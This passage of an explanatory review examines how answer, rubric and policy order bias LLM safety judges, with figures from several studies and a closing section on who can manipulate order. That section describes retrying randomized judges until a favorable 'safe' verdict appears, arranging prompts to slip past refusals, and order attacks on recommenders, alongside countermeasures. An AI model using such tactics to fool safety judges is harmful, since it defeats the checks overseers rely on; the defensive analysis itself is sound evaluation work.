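The solution is to vary the feature while keeping the content fixed, as a swap test does with position. Xu, Zeng and colleagues measured the bias by presenting the same content at two levels of elaboration. Similarly, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added an apology to a copy of an answer.

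No correction can recover a preference that the judge doesn't have. If a judge chooses only by position, its corrected results don't show which response is safer. Randomizing the order gives each model about half of the wins, counting disagreements as ties makes every comparison a tie, and averaging across both orders gives every response 50%.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B comes close to this limit. In the data that *OSCAR* analyzes, the model chose the first response in more than 99% of the judgments on pairs shown in both orders. In the test on new questions, its estimated sensitivity to quality was zero even with the position term. A judge like this could give a safe model and a dangerous one about half of the wins each.

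An evaluator who reports a balanced win rate should also report position consistency. A 50% win rate with 95% consistency means the two models won about the same number of clear comparisons. With 1% consistency, the same win rate gives almost no information about which model is safer.

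## What order effects mean for safety rankings and for manipulation

Evaluators use a judge's verdicts to rank models by safety, to estimate how often a model causes harm, and to decide individual cases, such as whether to block a response. An order effect too small to change a ranking can still change the decision in an individual case.

### Ranking models

Suppose a judge that never declares a tie compares models A and B. Model A wins a share $w$ of the pairs in both orders, and model B wins a share $l$. The first slot wins both times in a share $f$, and the second slot does in a share $g$. Model A has more clear wins, so $w>l$. But if A always comes second, it still loses overall when

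$$f-g > w-l.$$

The left side is the judge's net preference for the first slot. With the safety judge whose win rates moved by 29 points, a model that was always in the unfavored slot would need to lead by about 29 points in clear wins to rank higher.

Random order turns each flipped pair into a coin toss. Over $n$ pairs, this adds noise to the win rate with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{f+g}{4n}}.$$

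If 30% of pairs flip, the noise is 2.7 points with 100 pairs and 0.9 points with 1,000. In the earlier 100-pair example, a fixed order moved each model's win rate by 7 points, and using more pairs wouldn't reduce that error.

Judging each pair of responses in both orders removes the noise from order but doubles the number of calls. For two evenly matched models compared on $n$ pairs, the variance of the win rate is $\text{PC}/(4n)$, where PC is position consistency. Using the extra calls to judge $n$ new pairs instead, with every pair judged once in random order, gives a variance of $1/(8n)$, which is lower whenever consistency is above 50%. An evaluator who only needs a ranking can therefore use random order and more questions, but won't learn how many verdicts depend on order.

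A fixed order distorts win rates but preserves the ranking if every model is compared with the same baseline, the baseline always comes first, and the slot preference stays the same, because all the models are then affected equally. The ranking can be wrong when different models occupy different slots, or when the slot preference varies with what the models write.

Ayyagari provides evidence that small amounts of noise average out. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged ten models against a baseline ten times on two general benchmarks. About 5% of individual verdicts differed between any two runs, yet the top group always contained the same models, whatever its size, and no model went from beating the baseline to losing to it. Claude Sonnet judges were noisier, and their top three or top five differed in roughly half of the pairs of runs. Ayyagari also swapped the order of the answers in a comparison of two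 models of very different ability. The overall winner stayed the same, but a ranking is most likely to survive a swap when the gap in ability is wide.

### Estimating a rate of harm

Random errors don't cancel in a rate. Let $h$ be the true share of harmful responses, $a$ the share of harmless responses that the judge wrongly calls harmful and $b$ the share of harmful ones that it misses. The measured rate is

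$$h(1-b)+(1-h)a.$$

Suppose that randomly reordering a rubric makes the judge misclassify 5% of harmless responses and 5% of harmful ones. A model that gives harmful responses 5% of the time then gets a measured rate of 9.5%, because there are many more harmless responses to misjudge. Testing more responses doesn't remove this error. A second model with a true rate of 10% would get a measured rate of 14%. The ranking is still right, but the second model no longer looks twice as harmful as the first.

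The definition of the rate matters too, as the both-orders rule in *LongSafety* showed.

Most safety benchmarks have a judge label one response at a time, so there is no pair of responses to swap. The best available evidence of how much a judge's settings can change the measured rate of harmful responses comes from varying the wording of its prompt. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' responses to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every response with 12 different prompts. All 12 defined harm in the same way, but some told the judge to check each claim separately, and some told it to act as an expert.

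DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the prompt, a difference of 24.2 points. Most of that difference came from superficial rewording, since prompts with the same structure and role differed by up to 20.1 points. GPT-4.1's rate varied by only 2.1 points. Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which prompt was most accurate.

Averaged over the six models, the harmful rate ranged from 5.7% to 17.6%, a spread of about 12 points. Much of that spread came from copyright requests, which make up a quarter of HarmBench. Their rate moved by 39.6 points, enough to account for about 10 of the 12. People can reasonably disagree about whether paraphrasing a protected text is harmful. The rate moved by 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests and by 3.5 for cybercrime.

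The rankings varied less than the rates. On average, switching from one prompt to another changed the order of fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models, and DeepSeek V3 was the least safe under all 12 prompts. The models in the middle changed places. In 84% of statistical resamples, GLM-5 was safer than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under some prompts and less safe under others. Zhang describes MiniMax M2's rank as the safest model as stable, but in the same analysis, its order with GPT-4.1 reversed in 51.5% of resamples.

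### Deciding a single case

As with comments judged in batches, errors that cancel out on average can still decide an individual case.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, describe a verdict that depended on order. Their judges read a written safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, then label the agent's behavior safe or unsafe. In one record, the agent correctly refused a clearly illegal request, but the judge called its behavior unsafe. It gave the same verdict on every rerun, so rerunning the original prompt would not have exposed the mistake. When the researchers moved the policy's exception clause to the front, the verdict changed to safe, even though the exception was irrelevant to the case.

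A judge can also recognize a problem in one order and miss it in the other. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked a model to choose between an original machine learning experiment and a version with a planted flaw. The model often chose the original in only one of the two orders. Its explanation for that correct choice usually identified the flaw, so most of these choices were not lucky guesses. If safety judges behave the same way, a disagreement between orders is a good reason for a person to read both explanations.

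Judging both orders shows which cases depend on order, but someone still has to decide those cases. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, a Qwen judge made four calls per decision, using two wordings in both orders. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 made its verdicts depend more on order, and even splits rose from 19% to 39% of decisions. Wrong decisions fell by 12.8 points, but cases without a winner rose by 14.7. By these figures, the lower temperature is worthwhile if sending a case to a person is less than about 87% as bad as a wrong decision. The questions tested correctness and instruction following, and in safety work a wrong decision may be far worse than a review.

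### How order compares with wording

Weng and colleagues tested how both kinds of change affect safety judgments. A language model rewrote the policy by replacing terms with synonyms, restructuring sentences, or moving exceptions from the middle to a section at the front. Three people checked that the meaning stayed the same. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed, minus the percentage that changed on a plain rerun. Negative numbers mean the rewrite changed fewer verdicts than a rerun did.

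| Judge | Synonyms | Restructured sentences | Exceptions moved to the front | Changed on rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.1 | 3.5 | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 9.1 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.8 | 10.4 | 6.6 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.6 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −1.5 | 0.0 | −0.8 | 6.3 |

Moving the exceptions changed more verdicts than replacing words did for all four smaller judges, although the difference was slight for Gemini. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol showed no effect beyond its ordinary noise. Rewrites that restructure sentences are harder to classify because some also reorder clauses. Putting an exception in a separate section may also make it more noticeable, so its new position may not be the only cause of the changed verdicts.

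Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of judges' verdicts, while rewording a policy without changing its meaning changed at most 10.4%. These figures from Weng and colleagues don't support their conclusion that judges react about as strongly to such rewording as to real changes in policy.

In another test, they put the conditions for a safe verdict before those for an unsafe one, and three of the smaller judges then leaned toward "safe". Because the verdicts mostly changed in one direction, this could shift a measured rate of harm. However, the rewrites also altered the policy's default rule, so the result isn't purely an order effect.

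*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* compares order and wording more exactly, though not on safety. It tested 48 wordings in both answer orders and measured how much each cause contributed to the chance that two verdicts on the same pair would disagree. For Qwen, order contributed more than wording both at temperature 0 (17.8 percentage points against 5.4) and at temperature 1 (5.5 against 1.1). At temperature 1, ordinary randomness contributed more than either, at 35.4 points.

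Zhang's 24.2 points is the gap between the most extreme of 12 prompts. Two of those prompts picked at random would give DeepSeek V3, the model whose rate moved most, harmful-response rates about 10 points apart on average. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's study, a single order swap moved safety win rates by an average of 12 points. The two studies used different measures and different judges, but their results give no reason to treat order as minor compared with wording.

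### Whether larger errors make order unimportant

Other sources of error may be much larger than order effects, and the choice of judge is the most likely one. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, analyzed 141 items from AILuminate, a safety benchmark that sorts responses into 12 kinds of hazard. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score, and judges' disagreements about particular items accounted for another 16.7%. Wording alone accounted for less than 0.5%, but differences in how each judge reacted to wording accounted for 12.4%. This may partly explain why wording looks so much more important in Zhang's study, which used a single judge. Messing did not estimate the effect of order.

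*CyclicJudge* (2026) found an even larger share on MT-Bench, where the choice of judge produced over 94% of the variance when each judge scored one answer per question.

A large scoring error can leave a ranking unchanged if it affects all models equally, as when a strict judge lowers every score. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, found very similar rankings from three judges and from human raters. A fixed order in a head-to-head comparison helps one model at the other's expense, so it can distort a ranking more than a larger error that affects all models equally.

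The size of the order effect also depends on the judge. Norman and colleagues found a net slot preference of 0.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 25 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. An evaluator who switched from Pro to Flash to save money could turn a negligible order effect into a serious one.

Routine counterbalancing corrects order effects only in averages. It is also harder to apply to policies and rubrics than to pairs of answers, because a policy with ten clauses has over three million possible orders. Testing a few random orders would at least show whether the verdict is stable.

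### What evaluators say they do

Whether counterbalancing is routine depends partly on what evaluators report. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), a study of training models on the preferences of representative groups of people, is a good example. The researchers tested 15,000 rankings of five responses and found that each position produced the top choice between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, where 20% would be neutral. Although the effect was small, they then randomized the order separately for every judge call.

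*CodeJudgeBench* (2025), a test of judges on coding tasks, reports accuracy separately for each position of the correct answer. The two figures differed by up to 14 points. Readers can therefore see how much position affects the judge they plan to use.

According to Messing, OpenAI bases the margins of error in its system cards (the safety reports it publishes with new models) on repeated attempts at each problem, and warns that these margins can be too narrow. Repeating the tested model's attempts doesn't measure how much verdicts change when the judge's prompt is reordered. The first version of AILuminate combined several judges. Since version 1.2, it has used one evaluator that always gives the same verdict on the same input, which removes noise between reruns but not order effects.

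Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares two graders, Claude and GPT-5, that rate pairs of responses for political even-handedness. Their results differed most for Llama 4, and Anthropic traced the gap to different standards for what counts as even-handed. *BARC-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents take harmful actions during harmless-looking tasks, compares the verdicts of its judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, with those of three human reviewers. The judge agreed with the reviewers' majority verdict on 90.0% of 300 attempts.

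These accounts of the graders don't mention order, but that doesn't show that the graders are biased or that nobody checked. BARC-Bench's judge evaluates one attempt at a time, so there is no pair to swap, although the order of its rubric items could matter. Anthropic's graders assess two responses together, so swapping the responses would help show whether order affects their judgments.

Broader surveys suggest that readers can't assume that such checks were done. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They also found no common safety protocol across the leading models they examined. None of the ten benchmarks Messing surveyed reported how much of its variance came from wording or temperature. A benchmark report could address order effects in one sentence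 by stating the order used and the share of verdicts that changed under a different order.

### Who controls the order

Order effects can also allow manipulation, but only by someone who controls the order or can retry until a favorable one comes up.

| Who | What they control | What they could gain | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | The order of answers, rubric levels and policy clauses | A better result for a favored model | A published order chosen before seeing results, or results from both orders |
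| Model developer | The order in its own tests and which runs it publishes | A better safety score | Both orders for every pair and publication of all runs |
| User | The arrangement of a prompt and the earlier turns of a conversation | An answer that the model would otherwise refuse | A separate check of each request, in addition to a check of the whole conversation |
| Author of a retrieved document | The document's text and, indirectly, its place in search results | A better place in a recommendation | Separate scoring of each document, or a model that ignores order |

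Evaluators have the most direct control over order. An evaluator who chooses the order after seeing the results could reverse a close ranking without changing any answers. Outside auditors can detect this if they have the answers and can rerun the comparisons in both orders.

A developer could raise a model's win rate without deliberately choosing an order, by trying several random orders and reporting the best result. With 100 pairs, 30% of which flip when the order is swapped, the best of 27 random orders would raise the win rate by about 5.5 points on average. With 1,000 pairs, the gain would be about 1.7 points. Judging every pair in both orders removes this opportunity because the result no longer depends on which order was drawn.

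Messing cites a real case in which Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before launch, and estimates what a developer could gain by publishing only the best of 27. With one judge and one prompt, the gain would be 41 points on Arena's rating scale, enough to win about 56% of comparisons against an equally good model. Averaging over three judges and five prompts would reduce it to 7 points, or about 51% of comparisons. These figures include all the noise in the ratings. Most of the noise from the evaluation settings comes from the choice of judge, so a developer who can choose the judge has more to gain from that than from choosing the order.

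Users arrange their own messages, and evaluators can't counterbalance a conversation that a user has already written. Checking each request separately prevents the surrounding text from hiding a harmful one but, like chunking, can miss harm spread over several messages.

Randomizing order can let users manipulate a verdict by submitting the same material repeatedly. Suppose the verdict depends on the order of the rubric, and the system picks a new order each time. If each attempt has a 50% chance of a favorable verdict, three attempts would produce at least one 87.5% of the time. The system can prevent this by storing the first verdict and reusing it for identical material, or by requiring a "safe" verdict in several orders before approving anything.

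An author whose document appears in search results usually has the least control over order, because the search system decides the document's position. The client of a recommendation service may have much more, since some services let the client supply the list in any order. Zhang, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Ranked by Position*, found that controlling the order alone could bring up to 57% of irrelevant items into a recommender's top five. They tested product recommendations, so the figure doesn't carry over to safety judgments.

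The controls tested are relevant to any system that ranks a list. On film recommendations, order alone could promote 12.0% of irrelevant items in the original model, and training on shuffled lists only reduced this to 11.7%. Adding a penalty for scores that changed with the order reduced it to 0.7%. Scoring every item separately, or using a model that ignores the order of the list, reduced it to zero. Both methods also made the recommendations somewhat less accurate, so a service has to decide whether the people who supply its lists have enough to gain from manipulating them to justify the loss of accuracy.
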